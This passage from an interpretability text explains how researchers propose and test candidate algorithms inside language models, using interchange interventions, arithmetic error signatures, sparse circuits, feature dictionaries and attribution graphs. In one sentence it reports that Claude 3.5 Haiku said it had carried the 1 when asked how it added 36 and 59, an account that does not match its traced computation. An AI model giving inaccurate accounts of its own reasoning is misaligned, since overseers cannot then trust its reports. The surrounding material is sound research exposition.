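If a swap changes the numbers of the characters and containers early on, the candidate also predicts that the answer will stay the same, because the labels and the question change together and still match. The answer did stay the same. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the question's numbers changed, the answer switched to the other drink.

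The researchers designed this candidate by hand, but they already knew a good deal about how the model works internally. Probably no one would have arrived at it from the task alone. The numbering came from Dai and others (2024), who had found such order labels inside language models. The lookback resembles attention, the operation that transformers use to fetch information from earlier tokens. The researchers had also used coarser swaps to trace where information about the characters, containers and drinks travels.

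They then extended the stories with sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Now Bob knows about the coffee, but the candidate algorithm has no variable that could give him this knowledge. Prakash and colleagues therefore added a third lookback, with a label for the sentence about who sees whom. Swapping the activations of that sentence changed the answer only up to layer 23, while swapping those of the question changed it only after layer 31. Between these layers, neither swap worked alone. They suspected that each swap had changed only one copy of the label, leaving a mismatch, so they swapped both together, which changed the answer at every layer from 10 onwards.

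The evidence suggests that the third lookback fetches the number of the character whom Bob observes, but two characters are too few to be sure. Stories with three characters might settle this, but none of the three models that the researchers studied could reliably answer questions about who sees whom in those stories. The published pseudocode, which covers the stories without observation, has no rule that produces "unknown". Running the code on all the questions, as in step 4 of the procedure, would have revealed this small omission.

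### How fine the variables should be

A researcher who has a working algorithm still has to decide how much of it to name. Geiger and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that three operations turn a detailed model into a coarser one, and price tagging has an example of each:

- Dropping a variable. Without R, the Left and Right Boundary model becomes Left Boundary, which still checks the upper bound but gives the result no name.
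- Merging variables. L and R together say whether the amount is below, inside or above the bracket, so one variable with three values can replace them.
- Merging values. Suppose the network computes the amount minus the lower bound, such as 3.50. Treating all positive differences as True and all negative ones as False gives L.

A valid coarsening of a correct model is also correct. If Alpaca computes L and R, then the Left Boundary candidate has to pass, and passing doesn't show whether Alpaca also computes R. The top two rows of the table are therefore compatible. The coarsest model has only an input and an output, and it fits any network that gets the task right. The most detailed model is the network itself, which also fits perfectly. The score alone therefore can't determine the right level of detail.

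A coarse candidate can also do well at a place where it is wrong. This explains the middling score that Puyin and colleagues got when they tested for the final answer before the end of the prompt. As they later found, the network holds only o3 there. The function is y = (o1 AND o2) OR o3, and each of the three facts is true half the time. If o3 is true in the source, the source's answer is True and so is the network's output after the swap. If o3 is false, the source's answer is its own o1 AND o2, while the network returns the base's o1 AND o2. Each of these is true a quarter of the time, so they agree in 1/16 + 9/16 = 10/16 of cases. Altogether:

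expected IIA = 1/2 + 1/2 × 10/16 ≈ 0.81

A candidate with no intermediate variables has a measured accuracy of about 0.78, because the final answer usually equals o3. Variables with only two values are especially prone to this, since many different things inside a network agree with them most of the time.

These examples suggest splitting a variable only as long as the parts predict a different output for some swap. The difference between the amount and the lower bound fails this test because only its sign affects the answer. Replacing the difference therefore has the same effect as replacing L for every pair of inputs, so no experiment on this task could distinguish which one Alpaca stores. The variable with the values "below", "inside" and "above" also fails, because it determines the answer. Replacing it always gives the source's answer, as in the trivial rival.

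The rule doesn't cover how to interpret a split that is testable but scores a little lower. L alone scored 0.90, and L and R together scored 0.86. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of aligning two variables at once. That is plausible, but Alpaca might also represent the upper check less cleanly than the lower one. Testing R by itself would have been the natural way to find out, but none of the four candidates does this.

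### Reporting the candidates that failed

Published studies differ in how much they report about rejected candidates. The price-tagging paper gives full results for two rejected candidates. The 2020 study tested one algorithm, and the 2021 study tested parts of one. The main text of the belief-tracking paper presents one model for each kind of story and no rejected versions, though the "beer" result counts against simple copying. Readers of these papers can't tell how many ideas were tried before one worked.

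A reported score is usually the best of many attempts. For each price-tagging candidate, it was the highest IIA from a search over seven layers and a series of token positions, with three random starts. Any candidate benefits from that much searching, including a wrong one. Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity went through the same search and scored 0.70 and 0.72, which is the most useful available estimate of what a wrong but sensible algorithm scores on this task. A score of 0.86 is about 0.15 higher than theirs, a much smaller lead than the more than 0.30 it has over a random rotation.

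## Narrowing the candidates by behaviour

The easiest way to narrow the candidates is to look at the network's outputs. Researchers can do this without access to activations, even when a company offers the model only as an online service. They look for a behavioural signature, which is a pattern of outputs or errors that one candidate predicts and another does not. To find one, they run every candidate on the same inputs, discard the inputs on which all candidates give the same output, and run the network on the rest.

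### Three ways to add 147 and 255

- Full carrying adds the units first. 7 + 5 is 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. The tens come to 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1 again, and the hundreds come to 4. The answer is 402.
- No carrying adds each column separately and keeps the last digit of each sum, like the faulty cash register. The answer is 392.
- One-digit lookahead works from left to right, the order in which language models write. To decide whether a column receives a carry, it checks the digits one place to the right and no further. For the hundreds it finds 4 + 5 = 9, which is too small to carry, so it writes 3. For the tens it finds 7 + 5 = 12, so it adds the carry and writes 0. The answer is 302.

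A single sum separates all three, but most sums would not. All three algorithms give 355 for 231 + 124.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed the lookahead as an account of how language models add. Their version allows for the possibility that a 9 becomes a 10 if a carry arrives from further right. Since it can't see whether that happens, it picks at random, and 147 + 255 comes out as 302 half the time and 402 the other half. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models that write one digit at a time, on 100 sums of each of the following types:

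| Example | Full carrying | No carrying | One-digit lookahead | Mistral: first digit right | Gemma: first digit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 355 | 355 | 355 | 100% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 | 361 | 351 | 361 | 100% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 | 415 | 315 | 415 | 100% | 99% |
| 246 + 155 | 401 | 391 | 301 or 401 | 77% | 81% |
| 256 + 142 | 398 | 398 | 398 or 498 | 71% | 86% |

The models' behaviour rules out an algorithm that never carries, because it would get the first digit of every sum like 252 + 163 wrong. It also rules out flawless full carrying, because the models had trouble in two rows. The lookahead predicts trouble only in those two rows, although it predicts 50% accuracy there and both models did much better.

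Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that the lookahead should get 97.4% of first digits right overall, close to what the models achieved (94.6% to 98.0%). But they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. The most common sum is 9, produced by 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the prediction for random numbers should be about 95%. The results for the five types of sum are therefore better evidence than the overall match.

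Signatures also depend on how the network splits its answer into tokens. Llama-3 8B writes 402 as a single token and made almost no errors on these sums. When Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers, which it writes as two tokens, its accuracy fell sharply on sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry has to travel two places to reach the first token.

### A rival explanation of the same errors

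Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain carry errors differently. They propose that the model estimates one continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. For the hundreds column of a three-digit sum it is

Φ = (sum of the tens digits) ÷ 10 + (sum of the units digits) ÷ 100

For 147 + 255 this gives 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the correct carry is 1. A little noise can push the estimate below 1, which changes the answer to 302. For 256 + 142 the potential is 0.98, and noise can push it above 1. The noisy estimate predicts errors in the same two rows as the lookahead.

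Distinguishing the two candidates requires other inputs. In 161 + 240 the tens digits make 10, so the lookahead always gets the carry right, but the potential is 1.01. In 140 + 250 the tens digits make 9, so the lookahead has to guess, but the potential is only 0.90. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the noisy estimate would get the first digit wrong in 42% of cases for 161 + 240 and in 2% for 140 + 250. The lookahead would get it wrong in 0% and 50% of cases, respectively.

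The published results weakly favour the lookahead for Mistral and Gemma. With random digits, about a fifth of sums like 252 + 163 would have tens digits that make exactly 10. If noise caused the errors, the models should get these wrong about as often as sums like 246 + 155, which would give roughly four errors in 100 sums. Mistral made none and Gemma made one. Wen and colleagues studied a different model, Qwen3-4B, on sums of three 10-digit numbers, and found that its errors cluster where the potential is near a whole number. Each explanation may be right for the models it was meant to explain.

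Larger models make recognisable errors too. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Two error patterns accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5:

- A close-carry error occurs when the first wrong digit is 1 too low and the column to its right totals 10, or 1 too high and that column totals 9.
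- A misalignment error occurs when the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one place gives an answer that starts with 567900 instead of 679011.

We can't use the close-carry count to choose between the lookahead and the noisy estimate. The column totals include any incoming carry, so the count includes both digits that sum to 10 on their own, which the lookahead handles, and digits that sum to 9 and receive a carry, which the lookahead doesn't handle. Misalignment errors are more useful for finding new candidates because none of the algorithms above would produce them. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, and its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits. A candidate for these models probably needs a step that lines up the digits before adding them.

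An unexplained pattern in a model's behaviour can likewise suggest a variable to test. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested whether the noisy estimate also explains errors in multiplication. For Qwen3.5-2B, it fitted worse than a flat line. But 92.7% of the 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column had the same parity (odd or even) as the right digit. Guessing would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the right digit's parity.

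One candidate that would behave like this stores a digit as two variables, its remainders after division by 2 and by 5, and loses the second more often than the first. The two remainders together determine the digit. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B showed no such pattern, but they were much less accurate, so the comparison doesn't show whether they store digits differently.

### Tracking the order of shuffled objects

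*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) compares four candidate algorithms on a task where each makes clear predictions. The network reads a sequence of shuffles and must give the final order of the objects. The shuffle 42315 moves the first object to fourth place, leaves the second in place, and so on, turning ABCDE into DBCAE. A second shuffle, 12534, turns that into DBAEC. The task matters because many other problems that involve tracking a changing situation can be rewritten as shuffles of five objects.

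The candidates are:

- Sequential: apply the shuffles one at a time, one per layer.
- Parallel: compute the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. For three objects a method of this kind exists, but for five nobody knows one.
- Associative: combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. The stretch covered doubles with every layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles.
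- Parity-associative: work out the parity of the final order in a few early layers, and the rest by the associative method.

The parity of an order is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps of two objects to reach it. The shuffle 42315 is one swap, so it is odd. A network only has to count the odd shuffles to find the parity of the final order. With three objects there are six possible orders, and knowing the parity narrows these to three.

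Two of their tests look inside the network. In the first, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's activations, tries to read off the final order at each layer. The second is patching, a relative of the interchange intervention. The researchers run the network on a sequence with a different first shuffle, restore the original activations for the first few tokens at one layer, and see whether the original answer returns. The table lists what each algorithm predicts, where t is the number of shuffles and l the number of layers so far:

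| Test | Sequential | Parallel | Associative | Parity-associative | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence whose order a probe can read at layer l | About l | Any, after a few layers | About 2^l | About 2^l, but parity at any length after a few layers | Activations |
| Tokens to restore at layer l to bring back the answer | About l | Few at first, then all t | About 2^l | A mixture of the parallel and associative patterns | Activations |
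| Longest sequences the network gets right | About one shuffle per layer | No prediction | Order and parity fail at the same length | Parity stays right for longer than order | Outputs |
| What it learns first in training | No prediction | No prediction | Order and parity together | Parity | Outputs during training |

The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on sequences of 100 shuffles. Correct outputs alone count against a sequential algorithm that applies one shuffle per layer, since a model with 12 layers can't apply 100 shuffles that way. The internal tests found no sign of this algorithm or of the parallel one. Each trained model consistently matched one of the other two algorithms, and probing and patching always agreed on which one.

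Which of the two algorithms a model learned was partly luck, since changing only the order of the training data could change the result. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, and those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-associative one. The pretrained Pythia models learned the parity-associative algorithm instead if the researchers first trained them to predict parity.

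The two behavioural predictions agreed with the internal tests, so Li and colleagues could use them to sort many more models after 10,000 training steps. They checked whether parity stayed correct at lengths where the order was wrong. They still describe their signatures as "necessary, but not sufficient" for showing that a network runs an algorithm. They also knew of no earlier proposal of the parity-associative algorithm, so someone who took candidates from the literature would have had only the associative algorithm for these models, and it would have seemed to fit poorly for no obvious reason.

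### Difficulty as evidence

Psychologists have long used difficulty to choose between algorithms. In Saul Sternberg's experiments in the 1960s, people memorised up to six digits, then saw one digit and indicated whether it was on their list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, whether the answer was yes or no. Someone who checks the digits one by one and stops at a match would check 3.5 out of six on average for a yes and all six for a no, so each extra digit should add half as much time to a yes as to a no. The equal increases counted against that algorithm and in favour of one that always checks the whole list.

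Sternberg's additive-factors method (1969) extends this to finding the stages of a process. Suppose people take 470 milliseconds with two digits on the list and 620 with six, and blurring the digit on the screen raises these times to 540 and 690. Blurring adds 70 milliseconds in both cases, so it probably slows a stage, such as recognising the digit, that is separate from searching the list. If it had added 70 milliseconds with two digits and 210 with six, blurring and list length would seem to affect the same stage, perhaps because people compare the blurred image with each remembered digit in turn. The inference isn't certain, because James McClelland showed in 1979 that stages that overlap in time can also produce nearly additive effects.

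Response times are uninformative for a network that answers in one pass, so researchers measure accuracy instead. If two steps fail independently, their success rates multiply. Suppose long carries reduce accuracy to 90% and an unfamiliar format reduces it to 80%. If they disturb separate steps, accuracy with both should be 72%. A result far from 72% would suggest that they disturb the same step.

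Behavioural tests can narrow the candidates only if they vary one factor at a time. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) tests small networks trained on two-digit sums in the format 49+07=056. Testing them on 289+173=0462 would change the layout, the size of the numbers and the carries at once, so the test sets start with small numbers in the three-digit layout. They then use larger numbers with no carry into the hundreds, such as 241+320=0561, and only after that add the carry. If a network fails on the first set, the cause is the layout, and the failure is little evidence of how the network carries.

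The way accuracy falls with length can also be informative. If a network had the same small chance of a slip at every step, accuracy would be (1 − p)^c after c steps. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this fits poorly. They propose that small errors in attention build up until they cross a threshold. In a simple case of their formula (two directions in which an error can go), accuracy is

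a = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r c²))

where r measures the noise. Take a network that is 63% accurate at 100 steps. Independent slips would make it about 80% accurate at 50 steps and 91% at 20, but this formula gives 98% and almost exactly 100%.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks and three models, and it fitted well in almost every case, including on tasks where the prompt spelled out the algorithm. Because the formula fits such different tasks, the shape of the curve is weak evidence of which algorithm a model is running. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and they suspect that the model uses different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. When they told the model to follow one particular algorithm, the formula fitted.

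### Comparing networks with known estimators

For some tasks, statisticians have already written down the candidates as formulas. In in-context regression, a prompt gives a network several pairs of numbers x and y and then a new x, and the network must predict y without any change to its weights. Suppose the pairs are (1, 1) and (2, 3), and the rule is assumed to be y = wx. Least squares chooses the w with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression also pulls w towards zero, with a strength λ:

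w = (sum of x·y) ÷ (sum of x² + λ)

Setting λ to 0 gives least squares. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and improves it in steps. The three predict different values at x = 3:

| Estimator | w | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 7 ÷ 5 = 1.40 | 4.2 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17 | 3.5 |
| One gradient step of size 0.1 | 0.1 × 7 = 0.70 | 2.1 |

These differences shrink quickly. After ten gradient steps, w is 1.399. If the prompt repeats the two pairs 100 times, ridge regression gives 1.397. The comparison therefore needs short, noisy prompts.

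*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) reports that the predictions of trained networks closely match those of all three estimators, and that which one they match depends on the depth of the network and the noise in the data. Very large networks approach the best possible (Bayesian) prediction. A task analysis would predict roughly this pattern. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), least squares recovers the rule when there are enough examples and no noise, ridge regression is optimal when the noise and the weights are both normally distributed, and gradient descent is a natural approximation when computation is limited.

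The match is in the predictions, though, and more than one algorithm can compute a least-squares answer. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that perform ridge regression and least squares in context, which shows that transformers can implement the candidates but not that training finds them. Some evidence in the 2022 study did come from inside the networks, whose late layers encode the estimated weights. When *From Words to Numbers* (2024) compared GPT-4 and Claude 3 with standard regression methods, researchers still disagreed about whether language models trained on ordinary text run gradient descent in context.

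### What outputs cannot separate

Algorithms that compute the same function, such as H1 and H2, give the same output on every input, so behaviour cannot distinguish them. The sum 147 + 255 was useful only because two of the three candidates make mistakes, so behaviour is most informative about networks that get some inputs wrong.

Agreement on the tested inputs can also mislead if those inputs cover too few cases. In the task that Puyin and colleagues gave to GPT-2, the rule "answer o3" would look correct to a researcher who tested only inputs where o1 and o2 are not both true.

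A network may also use different methods on different inputs, and average accuracy hides this. Suppose a model carries fully on half of the sums like 246 + 155 and guesses on the other half. It would get the first digit right 75% of the time, close to the 77% and 81% that Mistral and Gemma scored. Guesses that lean towards the right answer, or a noisy estimate of the carry, could produce the same accuracy. Repeating each sum in several formats and checking whether the model keeps failing on the same ones would help to separate these possibilities, but even consistent failures would not show what the network computes on the sums it gets right.

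## Turning weights, features and attribution graphs into causal models

A researcher can learn little from a network's outputs about how it gets its correct answers, so they eventually have to look inside. The weights stay the same for every input and determine which calculations the network can do. The activations change with each input, and splitting them into features gives some idea of what information they encode. An attribution graph estimates how those features combined to produce the answer to one prompt. Weights, features and attribution graphs can all suggest variables or rules, but the researcher still has to turn these into a candidate causal model.

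### Reading the weights

In a small enough network, reading the weights may be enough to find a candidate algorithm. For example, the weights of the small network for p AND q show which coordinate holds p. Researchers also found an algorithm for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) by reading the weights of a small transformer.

This rarely works for language models. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by forcing most weights to zero while training small models on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model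 that predicted code equally well.

One of these circuits decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. A signal marks each opening bracket, an attention head averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold t. As a causal model, this is roughly

d = opening brackets so far ÷ tokens so far

output = "]]" if d > t, otherwise "]"

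Task analysis would more likely have suggested counting the brackets. Counting and averaging agree on short lists, but the average shrinks as a list grows. Suppose t is 0.06. A nested list with two opening brackets has d = 0.10 after 20 tokens and 0.05 after 40, so the network should close the longer list with one bracket instead of two. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake on a flat list. Gao and colleagues found both errors, and long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the candidate, because nobody had used those inputs to build it.

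Understanding even a sparse circuit takes effort and some knowledge of the task. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace it without data from the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary dense models.

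Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, so they are unlikely to replace the models people want to understand. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

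Parameter decomposition works on an existing dense network. It splits the weights into parts, hoping that each part does one job. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the idea, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) changed how the method estimates which parts matter for an input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a new version to a whole language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

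W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly the activations point in its direction v and writes that amount in its direction u. For example, a piece with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2) reads the first number and adds twice that to the second.

Training searches for pieces such that only a few matter for any input and the rest can be removed, in any combination, without changing the output. Testing different combinations is important because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once could miss that they matter. Removing only one of them shifts the output by 3.

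The method found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token needs 205. Some pieces suggest a variable for a candidate model. For instance, one pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". However, the list of needed pieces is incomplete. With only those pieces, the network predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12% of its training. The researchers also used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to remove the other pieces. After 160 search steps, the outputs were about 30 times further from the original network's, on a standard measure, than after 20 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search would not be desirable anyway, but a candidate built only from the listed pieces could still lack a variable.

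### Feature dictionaries

Another way to deal with superposition is to leave the weights alone and look for better units in the activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations h from a long list of features, few of which are active at a time:

f = ReLU(E h + e), rebuilt h = D f + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts E, e, D and d to minimise

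‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × (sum of all the features in f)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity. The columns of D are the feature dictionary.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). On some input the activations are (−1, 1.74). Both neurons are active, so neither looks like a concept. A dictionary of the three directions can reproduce these activations with the second concept alone, at strength 2. It can also reproduce them with all three concepts, at strengths 1, 3 and 1, but the penalty on total strength favours the first solution because its total is 2 rather than 5.

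A person or a language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guesses a label for it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), agents tested and revised such labels, and a revised label beat the first attempt for 64 to 83% of features, depending on the language model used.

A labelled feature is an obvious choice for a variable in a causal model, but it may be narrower than the variable a candidate algorithm needs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve. A single variable for "the next word is *during*" would have to combine several features.

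### Attribution graphs

A dictionary doesn't show how the network computes one feature from others. To find this out, Ameisen and colleagues use a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder. Besides attention, transformers have MLP layers, which process each token separately. A transcoder learns to produce the output of the MLP layers from their input, so its features can stand in for the neurons. The contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is then

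contribution = activity of s × weight from s to t

and the contributions to t add up to its total input. Say a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". It contributes 1.0. If everything else contributes −0.3, the total is 0.7, and the second feature becomes active if its threshold is lower than that. An attribution graph shows the features active on one prompt, with these contributions as edges.

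The arithmetic works only because of two simplifications. The method takes the attention pattern (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) as given. It also adds error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the network's. Without these corrections, an 18-layer model with a transcoder in place of its MLP layers chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

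Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges. An automatic pruning step removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

### From a graph to a model of 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents an attribution graph in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to one for "the sum is about 92". The other handles the last digits, with 6 and 9 leading to "the sum ends in 5". The paths meet near the end and produce 95. This matches neither of the two natural guesses in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which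 are that the model has memorised a huge table of sums or that it carries as children do on paper. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had carried the 1, so its own explanation would have been a poor source of candidate algorithms.

A researcher could turn this graph into a testable model in five steps:

1. Collect graphs for many prompts, since one graph covers one sum. For addition, the Anthropic researchers also plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
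2. Group the features into variables. Here the last-digit path becomes D and the size path becomes B.
3. Give each variable a set of values. D can be any digit from 0 to 9. B can be any band of ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97. The graph only has "about 92", so the width is the researcher's choice. Ten is convenient because each last digit then occurs exactly once in the band.
4. Write the rules, choose base and source inputs, and predict the swaps, as for a textbook algorithm.
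5. Find an alignment and test it on prompts that played no part in building the model, such as other sums or sums in a different format.

For the rules, we need a way to compute the band without knowing the exact sum. One option is to place each number in a block of five. If 36 belongs to the block 33–37 and 59 to the block 55–59, their sum is at least 88 and at most 96, which fits inside the band from 88 to 97. The rules are:

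D = last digit of a + b

B = ten numbers, beginning at (start of a's block) + (start of b's block)

output = the number in B that ends in D

With D = 5, the output is 95. If the blocks for a start at numbers ending in 3 or 8, and the blocks for b start at numbers ending in 0 or 5, the candidate adds every pair of two-digit numbers correctly without computing a carry. The Anthropic researchers did not propose these blocks, and other rules would fit the graph as well.

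For the swaps, take 36 + 59 as the base and compare the candidate with the school method, which has variables for the units digit, the carry and the tens:

| Variable replaced | Source: 21 + 32 = 53 | Source: 14 + 24 = 38 |
|---|---|---|
| D, the last digit | 93 | 88 |
| B, the size band | 55 | 35 |
| Units digit in the school method | 93 | 98 |
| Carry in the school method | 85 | 85 |
| The final answer | 53 | 38 |
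| Something with no influence | 95 | 95 |

Swapping in a last digit of 3 should turn 95 into 93, but the school method also predicts 93, so a researcher who tried only this source would learn little about how the network combines the two paths. The second source, which swaps in an 8, separates the candidates because the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 8 is 88, whereas the school method keeps the tens digit of 95 and gives 98.

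### The interventions that Anthropic ran

Neither Anthropic paper reports these swaps for 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the features to the negative of their normal values. Inhibiting the last-digit features of either number weakened the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and inhibiting the rough-size features had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that D and B should be separate variables.

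The effects on the answer are harder to interpret. Inhibiting the features for the 6 in 36 gave 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Inhibiting those for the 9 should then have given 92, but it gave 91, and the researchers warn against reading much into such numbers. When they inhibited the feature that combines 6 and 9, the answer spread over a range of about five numbers. This suggests the remaining information about size may narrow the answer to fewer than ten numbers. If so, some last digits would match no number in that range, and the candidate algorithm would need a rule for those cases.

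The experiment closest to an interchange intervention used a different prompt. To give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a citation, the language model has to compute 1959 + 36 = 1995. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 is active here too. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the language model's prediction changed to 1998. The two-variable model predicts 1988 if its band runs from 88 to 97, so that band is wrong, at least for citations. A band from 90 to 99 would fit the result, and so would the school method.

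Swapping in each of the ten last digits, for many different sums, could distinguish the school method from one that uses a band. The school method always keeps the tens digit of the base, while a band keeps it for every last digit only if the band starts at a multiple of ten.

### Why a graph can mislead

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. In a review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call these graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds x and y. Claude might use a different method for small sums, which the graph for 36 + 59 would not show.

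Feature labels can be wrong even when the task is simple. Ameisen and colleagues at first took the feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed it in the text examples. A candidate algorithm based on that label would wrongly predict that the feature is also active for 2 + 3. They corrected the mistake by plotting the feature's activity on every two-digit sum. No such plot exists for features that represent vaguer concepts, such as the many related to refusing a request.

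The graphs also leave out why the model attends to one token rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt", a language model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended there because the preceding word was "Aunt". When Claude chose 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B but left out how the model determined which date was right. A candidate algorithm built from such a graph would have a variable for the answer but none for why the model chose it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) adds attention to the graphs by explaining it in terms of pairs of interacting features.

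Error nodes can hide parts of the model's computation. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Inactive features don't appear either, though their inactivity may cause the behaviour. In Claude, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves out the suppressed features unless someone thinks to add them.

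Interventions are meant to catch these problems, but those in the Anthropic papers are less strict tests than interchange interventions, which only use activations from a real source input. In an experiment that replaced "opposite" with "synonym", Lindsey and colleagues had to set the new features to six times their normal activity before the output changed. The researchers also typically tried several layer ranges and kept the one with the largest effect, so some of the apparent success may come from that selection, as it may when the best IIA is taken from a long search.

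### Can dictionaries reveal unknown concepts?

The best argument for dictionaries is that they have revealed mechanisms that researchers didn't expect. Lindsey and colleagues set out to show that Claude doesn't plan its rhymes, expecting it to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. In a poem whose first line ended with "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the second line began. In 25 other poems, they intervened before the second line to activate features for a word they had chosen, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. Given their expectations, a list of candidates written in advance would probably not have included planning.

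Researchers at the company Goodfire found a more obscure example in GPT-2. The task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and one feature promotes even numbers when the first year is odd. Nobody would propose this feature from a task analysis, because it doesn't help with the task.

However, "rabbit" and "even" are familiar concepts, and the surprise was where the network used them. These cases are therefore better evidence that dictionaries can reveal unexpected algorithms than that they can reveal concepts we have no words for. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are sceptical that dictionaries can reveal such concepts. They point out that a dictionary is one set of directions that rebuilds the activations well, and it may not be the only one. Descriptions of features can also score well on random structure, and a person who labels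 an unfamiliar feature may project a human concept onto it. They also mention that chess grandmasters improved after studying concepts extracted from a network, so unfamiliar concepts can sometimes be taught.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimates that a graph takes a few hours to understand, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

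Some structure may not fit into a dictionary of features. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues describes evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that records both size and position within repeating cycles, and add by rotating along it. Attribution graphs for addition instead show a collection of lookup features, because training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry. The two-variable model is compatible with either account because it needs only a rough size and a last digit, which a helix can also supply. A more detailed candidate, with one variable for each lookup feature, might describe the transcoder better than it describes the network.

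## Repairing a candidate that fits only some inputs

Candidate algorithms from textbooks or attribution graphs often get middling scores. But the input pairs on which a candidate fails may have something in common, which would suggest what the candidate lacks. Puyin and colleagues built a procedure on this idea and used it to work out which algorithm their GPT-2 runs on the logic formula.

### Which inputs can trade places

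The procedure has five steps:

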